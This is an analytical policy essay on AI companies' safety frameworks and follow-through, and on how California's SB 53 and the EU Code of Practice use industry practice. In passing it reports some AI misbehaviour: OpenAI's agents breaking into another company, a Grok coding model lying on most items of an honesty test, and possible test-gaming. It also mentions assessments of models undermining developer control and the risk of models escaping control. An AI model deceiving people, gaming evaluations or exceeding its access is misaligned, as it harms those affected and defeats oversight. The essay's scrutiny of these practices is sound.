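Whether a careful company reduces the overall danger by staying in the race depends on how much it lowers its rivals' risk. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless one has a 5% chance. If both continue, the total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or 5.95%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 5%. To justify continuing on safety grounds, the careful developer would have to cut its rival's risk from 5% to about 4%, perhaps by sharing safety research or persuading governments to regulate. That is possible, but Anthropic's statement that responsible developers would lose influence doesn't show that they have enough influence to do it.

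GovAI adds that a pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed others to act. It thinks a report concluding that the risk is too high but the company will go ahead anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. GovAI thinks Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

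Despite these criticisms, GovAI viewed the new policy more positively overall after a closer reading. It had doubted that Anthropic would pause under the old policy. If Anthropic had kept the promise to pause and then used its escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. GovAI thinks it is better to admit the constraint openly.

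Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the constraint. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argues that they spent years stalling regulation and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This objection is stronger against the industry as a whole than against Anthropic's decision in 2026, because a company that helped create a collective action problem may still be unable to solve it alone. But it has a duty to support rules that would bind everyone, and GovAI thinks Anthropic's efforts have fallen short of what its own argument requires.

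According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined frameworks across the industry. Their objection applies whatever a company's reason for the change. Companies set thresholds in advance so that they won't have to make the decision under commercial pressure, and they lose that benefit if they revise a threshold as their models approach it. Anthropic can reply that it changed its policy before reaching the higher levels and explained why, which is better than waiting until it had a finished model to sell.

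Later events offer a little evidence for both sides. On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. The pause supports Anthropic's claim that it would still consider stopping when its policy didn't require it. It also weakens the idea that restraint is always too expensive. However, one day's share price is a poor guide to the cost of a long pause, and withholding a release costs less than stopping development.

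The non-binding goals that replaced some of the old commitments have also had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical safeguards nearly three months before its target date. However, Anthropic chose the goal, had "moderate confidence" of reaching it, and itself judged whether it had succeeded.

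### When looking at rivals helps

Ignoring competitors also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum argues that fixed thresholds could handicap a developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to sustain such thresholds without industry-wide or international standards. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of its models takes computing power that a rival without such monitoring can use for something else.

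Safety can also benefit a developer, though. Williams and colleagues point out that a company known for safety may attract customers, partners and staff, be better prepared for future regulation, and suffer less damage to its reputation after an incident. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its own agents had broken into another company, so doing less monitoring had downsides too.

The Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to compare them. The commitment would require companies to improve only if "baseline" meant something stricter than the weakest company's safeguards, such as the industry average, because every company already matches the weakest.

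Other industries use comparison to set a minimum level of safety. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

AI companies have also raised their standards by looking at one another. Anthropic says its 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, though METR was promoting the same idea at the time and deserves some of the credit. Anthropic also says that some companies have introduced classifiers like its own to guard against biological weapons. The classifiers are better evidence of higher standards than the frameworks are, because a working classifier protects people in a way that policy text doesn't.

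Drift can also lower the risk developers accept. If six developers in turn each accepted 5% less risk than the last, the sixth would accept 26% less than the original standard. Anthropic's promise to match better protections could contribute to this, but it applies only when the company has strong evidence and the cost is comparable. Anthropic sets no such standard of evidence for concluding that its rivals are careless. For comparison to raise standards, a company would instead need to demand more evidence before going without a safeguard than before adding one.

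## Do the frameworks describe what developers do?

Even a well-worded protection helps only if the company puts it into practice. Comparing documents can therefore underrate a careful developer that publishes little and overrate one that promises a lot and doesn't deliver.

Suppose developer A promises 20 protections and provides 10 of them. Developer B promises 8, provides all 8, and provides 7 more that it has never written down. Comparing their frameworks puts A ahead, 20 to 8, but B has more protections in practice, 15 to 10. A would have to keep more than three-quarters of its promises to provide more protections than B.

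Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both errors and say that outsiders can't tell the two kinds of company apart without independent audits. Outsiders would also need audits to check most other promises about what happens inside a company, but anyone can see whether a company has published what it promised to publish.

There is some evidence that companies keep their commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could help someone make biological weapons. The companies reported tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. Frameworks are supposed to work this way, although the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

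### Grok 4 and xAI's missing thresholds

xAI's record in 2025 is the clearest example of a framework and a release that didn't match. In February the company published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. It released the model without a model card, even though it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. In August it published the final framework, and the draft's thresholds were gone.

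xAI could fairly say that a draft wasn't yet binding. It could also have decided that the benchmarks were a poor measure of danger, as Anthropic did when it stopped specifying its tests in advance. But a company that drops a threshold just after its model has passed it needs to explain why, or outsiders will reasonably suspect that it changed the rule to fit the model. The missing model card is harder to defend, because it left outsiders without xAI's own account of the test results when the model came out.

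Someone who compared only the final frameworks would have missed all of this, along with the softer wording on notifying law enforcement.

xAI's final framework did contain at least one firm number. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies. A week after publishing the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company responded that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

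That answer would be convincing only if xAI had exempted coding models before the release. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. The limit may have made xAI's models more honest, or xAI may only have gotten better at passing the test.

### Promises to the White House

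*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test of follow-through, based on an older set of promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, information sharing and security. The researchers used the wording of the commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then searched for what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and no point if the researchers found no such document.

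| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest company, OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Average company | 53.3% |
| Lowest company, Apple | 13.3% |
| Highest commitment, marking AI-generated audio and images | 92.2% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% |
| Lowest commitment, security of model weights | 17% |

The 92.2% is inflated because companies that don't make audio or image models automatically got the points. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

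Wang and colleagues give an average score for the security of model weights of 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The higher figure can't be right, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five each met at most two of the three indicators. The average can therefore be at most 20.8%, or ten of 48 possible points.

Two of the researchers scored every company separately before discussing their disagreements, which is a stronger check than SaferAI's review of existing scores. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. But companies met a little over half of the indicators, so two people awarding points at random at the same rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect, even though the questions were yes-or-no. They blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as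 a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams.

This method is a better guide to what companies do than comparing frameworks, but it can still underrate a secretive company. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it detects disloyal staff. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had published enough to meet each security indicator, so others could probably disclose more.

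It is also hard to tell whether the promises changed anything. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, but they would want to advertise that anyway. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the other companies 40.7%, which may only mean that large developers publish more. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done about a commitment, perhaps six months after making it. That would help show whether the commitment changed what they did.

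### Disputed releases in 2026

To show that a developer has departed from its framework, a critic has to name a specific promise and the act that broke it. For example, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the Future of Life Institute's winter index. Despite its title, the announcement measures companies against "emerging global standards" and doesn't identify a framework that any of them broke.

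In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered the Preparedness Framework's safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but later in the report it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

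OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was clear.

OpenAI's defence is weak even if its reading is correct, because a safeguard that depends on an ability nobody can measure may never apply. In other cases, OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. If it had been as cautious here, it would have had to apply the safeguards.

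The accusation against Google concerns an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, also released in February. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to running new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

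She may be right, but Google's commitment didn't depend on whether the model was new. A score that more than doubles is surely a material increase. If Google ran the further evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, but outsiders couldn't confirm it. The companies' answers in both disputes come from Gallagher's account. She is their accuser, so the companies might have put their own cases more strongly.

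She criticizes Anthropic for changing its rules, first by writing a thinner framework for legal compliance and then by dropping its promise to pause. A company that revises its policy before it acts hasn't broken the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. A company that gave in to this pressure would still appear to comply fully with its policy.

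### Checking reports against frameworks

To check whether a developer follows its framework, a reader can note from its latest report which tests it ran, who else did any testing, what it decided about its thresholds, and which safeguards it applied. The reader can then compare each of these with the version of the framework that was in force at the time. Comparing developers makes sense only after that, since a safeguard that one company has promised may be optional for another.

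OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity is detailed enough for most of this.

| Step | OpenAI's framework | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Must show whether the model can attack hardened systems without human help | ExploitBench, 20 newer software flaws, and attacks on a hardened browser and operating system |
| Outside testing | Largely at OpenAI's discretion | Specialists tested the model against hardened targets |
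| Threshold decision | High or Critical | Critical |
| Safeguards | In place during development, and enough to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Refusals, classifiers, limited access, isolation and monitoring |

The tests fit the threshold well, and OpenAI didn't avoid the most demanding classification. The safeguards are harder to check. OpenAI described its stricter isolation and monitoring only weeks before it released Astra. Whether it followed its own rule depends on when it first had reason to think Astra was Critical, and which protections it had by then. The framework also gives little detail about security at the Critical level, so there is little to compare those protections with.

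Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, which a comparison of documents would count as a gap. But FAR.AI found Claude Fable 5 hard to jailbreak in its July tests, which included cyberattacks. Anthropic evidently protects its models against cyber misuse even though its policy no longer mentions it, so the policy is a poor guide to its practice in this domain.

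Automated AI research offers a better check on Anthropic, whose threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. In August 2026 the company reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report that METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

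The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it did not show how close the decision was. If an estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.2, the true factor would have roughly a 44% chance of being above two. Whether the factor is above two matters because Anthropic's promises to delay development under certain conditions apply only to models that cross this threshold.

OpenAI could report the same acceleration and still be far below its own limit of five times the pace of 2024, unless progress without AI's help had also sped up a great deal since then. Two companies could therefore follow their frameworks, find the same evidence and reach opposite decisions.

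### Outside assessors inside the companies

METR noticed the difference between Anthropic's two reports because it had seen both. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give outsiders more access of this kind. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company should host outside evaluators who would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

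Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

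On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their terms, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of the terms. The table shows the three arrangements with the clearest rules on publication.

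| Assessor | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up research | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic may redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
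| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with at least one internal-only model | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

All three assessors may tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a body with authority over the company will see findings that the public can't. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

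These agreements go further than the frameworks, since Apollo's includes part of the promise of non-interference that all twelve frameworks lacked in 2025. OpenAI would get no credit for this on a scorecard that covered only its framework. However, the promise lasts only as long as the four-month contract.

METR's other work covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the two organisations have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of its monitoring. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but says it falls short of Altman's pledge.

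In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

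#### What the new access can verify

An assessor with this access can check whether a company's public account matches its private evidence. METR had done some of this checking before it had this access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with changes METR had anticipated in its updated review.

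Readers may not see the evidence, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it.

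Gyges argues that they shouldn't, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are serious weaknesses in an auditor. Still, METR has published facts that Anthropic might have preferred to leave out, including the figure of 1.97 and the extent of the redactions. Its reports are therefore useful evidence about Anthropic's practice, even though METR cannot make Anthropic change it.

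Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. For a framework, this would mean checking each promise. The assessments at OpenAI are narrower and concentrate on alignment and monitoring, so they won't show whether OpenAI judges its biological thresholds correctly or how fast AI is speeding up its research. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay protects users if the problem is a security flaw, but readers will want to know what the company was doing before the fix.

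METR is studying different questions at Anthropic and OpenAI, so its findings can't yet show which company follows its own framework more closely. METR has run a more comparable exercise before. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month, so that it could assess the risk of misaligned agents inside each company. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Repeating that exercise with questions about each company's own thresholds and safeguards would test the frameworks much more directly than comparing their wording.

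## How can rules use industry comparison without lowering the standard?

California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a European Code of Practice requires one from every developer that signs it. Both sets of rules refer to what the industry already does, which saves lawmakers from inventing safety practices for a technology that changes every few months. But a developer that only has to match its peers has no legal reason to do better, and its duty could weaken if its peers weaken their frameworks.

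### What California requires

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have revenues above $500 million a year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and risks from models it uses only internally.

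The developer only has to describe its approach. The law doesn't specify where a threshold should be, how well a safeguard must work or when a company must hold back a model. It refers to industry practice in the first of the ten topics, which is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't define that last phrase or name anyone to decide when a consensus exists.

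The law sets its own measure in a few places. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore claim this exception if the information is in a textbook, but not if its only other source is a rival's chatbot. This is stricter than the competitor-relative clauses some developers have written for themselves.

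### What the European Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Signing the Code of Practice is one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the Code's rules on severe risks. Independent experts led the drafting, and developers and others commented.

Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only two of the twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 survey covered manipulation, so the drafters didn't just copy the industry's usual list.

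For each of these risks, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's abilities or attackers get around its safeguards. It may continue developing or selling the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, a rule that SB 53 does not have. However, the signatory still chooses the tiers and decides what is acceptable, and it may express its risk estimates in words like "moderate" instead of numbers.

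In the Code, "best practice" means what developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods for testing models and modelling risks. So if every developer relied on the same outdated biology test, they could all be following best practice and still fall short of the Code. Safeguards only have to be "appropriate", which can include best practice, although the Code states that they will often have to be state of the art.

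A signatory can also do less, such as skipping outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which will rarely be the case for a rival's closed model. This last requirement removes much of the guesswork that makes competitor-relative clauses dangerous. The weak point is that a reference model doesn't need to have passed the Code's full assessment if it was already on the market when the Code came out and nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

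The Code is more lenient on security. It exempts a model from the security rules if at least one more capable model has weights that people can download, presumably because a thief has little reason to steal a model that is worse than a free one. But if one company releases a very capable model this way, other companies might no longer have to secure many of their weaker models, including against sabotage.

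### Why the laws resemble existing practice

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events to June 2026, compared six American state bills with the European Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law.

Several proposed requirements did not become law. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's RAISE Act also lost its outside evaluation requirement and a ban on deploying models that posed too high a risk. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because New York and Massachusetts quickly brought their own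 bills closer to it.

CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures the "minimum common denominator" that everyone involved could agree on. It says the laws are similar partly because the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in each process, much as shared advisers helped make the developers' frameworks similar. The similarity between the laws is therefore poor evidence that their requirements are enough.

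Still, putting existing practice into law has some value. Developers can no longer choose to publish nothing, and those that lag behind have to adopt at least the basics. Lawmakers can also go further than most companies have. Despite industry opposition, Illinois approved a bill that makes outside evaluation mandatory.

### The tugs without working radios

American courts faced a similar question after an accident in March 1928. Two tugs, the Montrose and the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Radio forecasts would have warned the masters to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, as four other tows did, but the only radios on board were the masters' own, and they weren't working. The owner of the tugs could point out that most of the industry didn't supply radios either.

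In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held the tugs liable anyway. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He also wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Common practice is therefore evidence of what is reasonable, but courts make the final decision.

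One shipping line in the case did supply radios, so the disregard wasn't universal. Hand said that when some have thought a device necessary, a court can at least conclude that they were right and the others too slack. His decision therefore applies most directly to a peer gap. His remark about universal disregard is relevant to a shared gap, but he didn't need it to decide the case.

Hand also reasoned that tugs should have radios because a suitable set was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection, and a tug without one had no way to learn of some dangers. The same considerations help decide whether to expect protections that no AI framework contains. None of the twelve 2025 frameworks described a process for searching a new model for unknown risks before release. Such a search needs expert time but no new invention, and the European Code now requires open-ended testing for unexpected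 behaviour. If a model caused a disaster through a risk that a modest search would have found, the fact that no other developer had promised to search would be a poor excuse.

That case would be harder to win than the one about the tugs. The master of the Montrose testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received a forecast like the one he missed. Someone suing an AI developer would have to show that a search would probably have found the danger and changed the company's decision. The company might also have searched without mentioning it in its framework. And Hand's reasoning has little force where no adequate protection exists yet, for example where no one can yet prove that a highly capable model won't escape control. A court could still ask whether the company should have released such a model at all.

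A 1932 shipping case doesn't determine how courts will treat AI companies, and courts usually act only after harm has occurred. To prevent irreversible disasters, lawmakers have to apply the case's principle in advance by deciding which precautions a developer must take even if its rivals don't.

### Why a fine can reward vague promises

Under SB 53, a large developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's Attorney General can sue to collect. This makes specific promises riskier. Suppose a company promises to repeat its tests every three months and has a 10% chance of missing a deadline. If a missed deadline always led to the maximum fine, the expected fine would be $100,000. If the company instead writes that it "may repeat its tests as appropriate", it can hardly violate its framework, so the expected fine is close to zero.

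For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.2% of that revenue. A fine that size could lead a lawyer to delete a promise the law doesn't require, but it is unlikely to stop a company from releasing a profitable model.

The law limits this problem in two ways. The Attorney General can seek a fine if a developer fails to publish a compliant framework, and could argue that an extremely vague one doesn't describe the company's approach. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. That rule covers statements beyond the legally required framework, so a company might violate it by falsely claiming to follow a voluntary policy.

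#### Two documents at one company

Companies can also keep their legal duties separate from their broader ambitions. According to TensorFeed, a website that tracks AI news, Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. Google DeepMind hadn't published a separate compliance document when TensorFeed compared the three.

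In its announcement, OpenAI calls the older Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and says it includes practices that go beyond the law. The newer Frontier Governance Framework is meant to meet what OpenAI calls "baseline legal requirements". But the older framework isn't stricter on every point.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
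| Models covered | No legal computing threshold | Those covered by Californian or European law |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | All four in the European Code |
| When safeguards apply | Before release at High, during development at Critical | As needed to keep risk "acceptable", with no list for each tier |
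| Rivals' models | May justify lower safeguards, under conditions | No such clause |
| Changes | OpenAI may revise the policy | Material changes published with reasons within 30 days |

The legal document covers more kinds of harm but is less specific about what OpenAI will do. For example, it says OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, a commitment that is hard to break. Its 50-death figure also leaves out the serious injuries that count under California law. An incident that killed 20 people and seriously injured 100 would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI says its definition of systemic risk includes catastrophic risks under the California law, so the omission may have little legal effect, but it could mislead readers.

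OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is a bigger concern. The European Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets none. It argues that monitoring after release handles manipulation better than testing beforehand. This may be true of influence campaigns, but the Code doesn't let signatories replace the tiers with other criteria for any of the four required risks. The public document is only a summary of the framework that OpenAI must give European regulators, so the full version might contain the missing tiers.

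The split also affects what happens when a company breaks a promise. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics relied on the Preparedness Framework, which they said required safeguards against misalignment once a model was High in cybersecurity. The Frontier Governance Framework has no rule linking the two. If a similar dispute arose now, the critics' strongest evidence would come from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI doesn't treat as its legal framework. A prosecutor could argue that it also fits the law's broad definition of a framework, but that argument might fail.

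### Rules that could raise the standard

Rules could require developers to explain why they lack a protection that several of their peers have. The European Code already does something similar for security. It lists specific measures, such as multi-factor authentication, and the purpose of each. A signatory may use a different measure, but must explain to regulators how it achieves the same purpose. A similar rule for other protections would reveal many cases where a developer lacks a protection its peers have, though it would not address gaps they all share. The rule should apply only where a developer's protections are weaker than its peers', because having to justify stricter ones would give developers another reason to follow the majority.

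Both sets of rules also require developers to give reasons for changing their frameworks. Under SB 53, a developer must publish its justification within 30 days of a material change, and under the Code, it must keep a changelog explaining how and why it made each update. These requirements make it harder to weaken a promise unnoticed, but they may not cover voluntary policies. For example, GovAI found no explanation for Anthropic's removal of radiological and nuclear risks from its Responsible Scaling Policy, but this wasn't necessarily a breach of the law, since Anthropic has a separate document for legal compliance.

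The Code has another useful rule that California lacks. At least once a year, a signatory must assess whether it has followed its framework, record any failures and the reasons for them, and plan how to prevent more. If regulators punished concealed failures more severely than admitted ones, companies would have less reason to avoid specific promises.

For shared gaps, lawmakers need a minimum standard that doesn't depend on what companies already do. The Code provides part of one. Signatories must protect their models against a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. They must also let outside evaluators study models after release, and generally can't block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. That rule addresses one of the gaps that all twelve 2025 frameworks shared. The Code leaves another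 shared gap open because it doesn't require a numerical risk tolerance.

Any fixed minimum will become outdated, and some companies will treat it as sufficient. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, and nobody has to review whether the ten topics are still enough.

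Regular revision won't raise the standard much if regulators base each new minimum on the industry median. Suppose six developers score 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80 on some protection, and regulators set the minimum at the median, 45. The three weakest developers rise to 45, which makes the new median 47.5. Repeating this moves the minimum toward 50, the fourth developer's score, but never above it unless the better developers improve. The median can fall if the better developers get worse. Regulators would therefore need a rule that the minimum can't drop just because industry practice gets worse, and evidence from outside the industry to raise it further.

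### Would a common measure of capability help?

Developers and regulators could compare models more easily if they had a common measure of capability. One candidate is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. The usual formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of words or word fragments in a text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5.

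Perplexity would be a poor basis for limiting how capable models may become. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while building a more dangerous agent. Companies normally want their models to score well on a benchmark, but under a limit they would benefit from a worse score, and might find ways to get one without making the model less capable.

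Even so, lawmakers need a better measure than computing power, which they use now. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS also points out that more efficient methods might give smaller models frontier abilities. SB 53 would miss those models unless California changed its threshold. The European threshold of 10²⁵ has the opposite problem, since the Code's drafters expected it to include hundreds of models within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. Both thresholds can become outdated, even though neither was copied from companies' safety practices.

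The Code's drafters suggested that European regulators also consider capability when they decide which models to cover. Perplexity might be more useful for that purpose than for deciding how dangerous a model is. Developers would first have to agree on which texts to use and how to calculate perplexity. If they do, Hand's principle is a good reason for somebody else to set the limit.

### The case for letting approaches differ

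Agreeing too early could also do harm. Nobody yet knows the best way to measure AI's effect on research or to define dangerous help with a weapon. Suppose each of five approaches independently has a 30% chance of working well. If a regulator picks one at random and requires everyone to use it, the chance of success is 30%. If five developers each try a different one, the chance that at least one works is

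1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

CSIS similarly describes American states as test beds for federal policy. Congress could learn from Illinois's rule on outside evaluation whether mandatory evaluation is practical before deciding on it. In June 2026 two members of Congress released a draft federal law that would override state laws on AI development for three years. The draft builds on what the states have done but could also stop them from trying anything new in that period. The European Code leaves some room for experiments, since its drafters wanted regulators to consider wider adoption of more efficient methods if a company can show that they are at least as safe.

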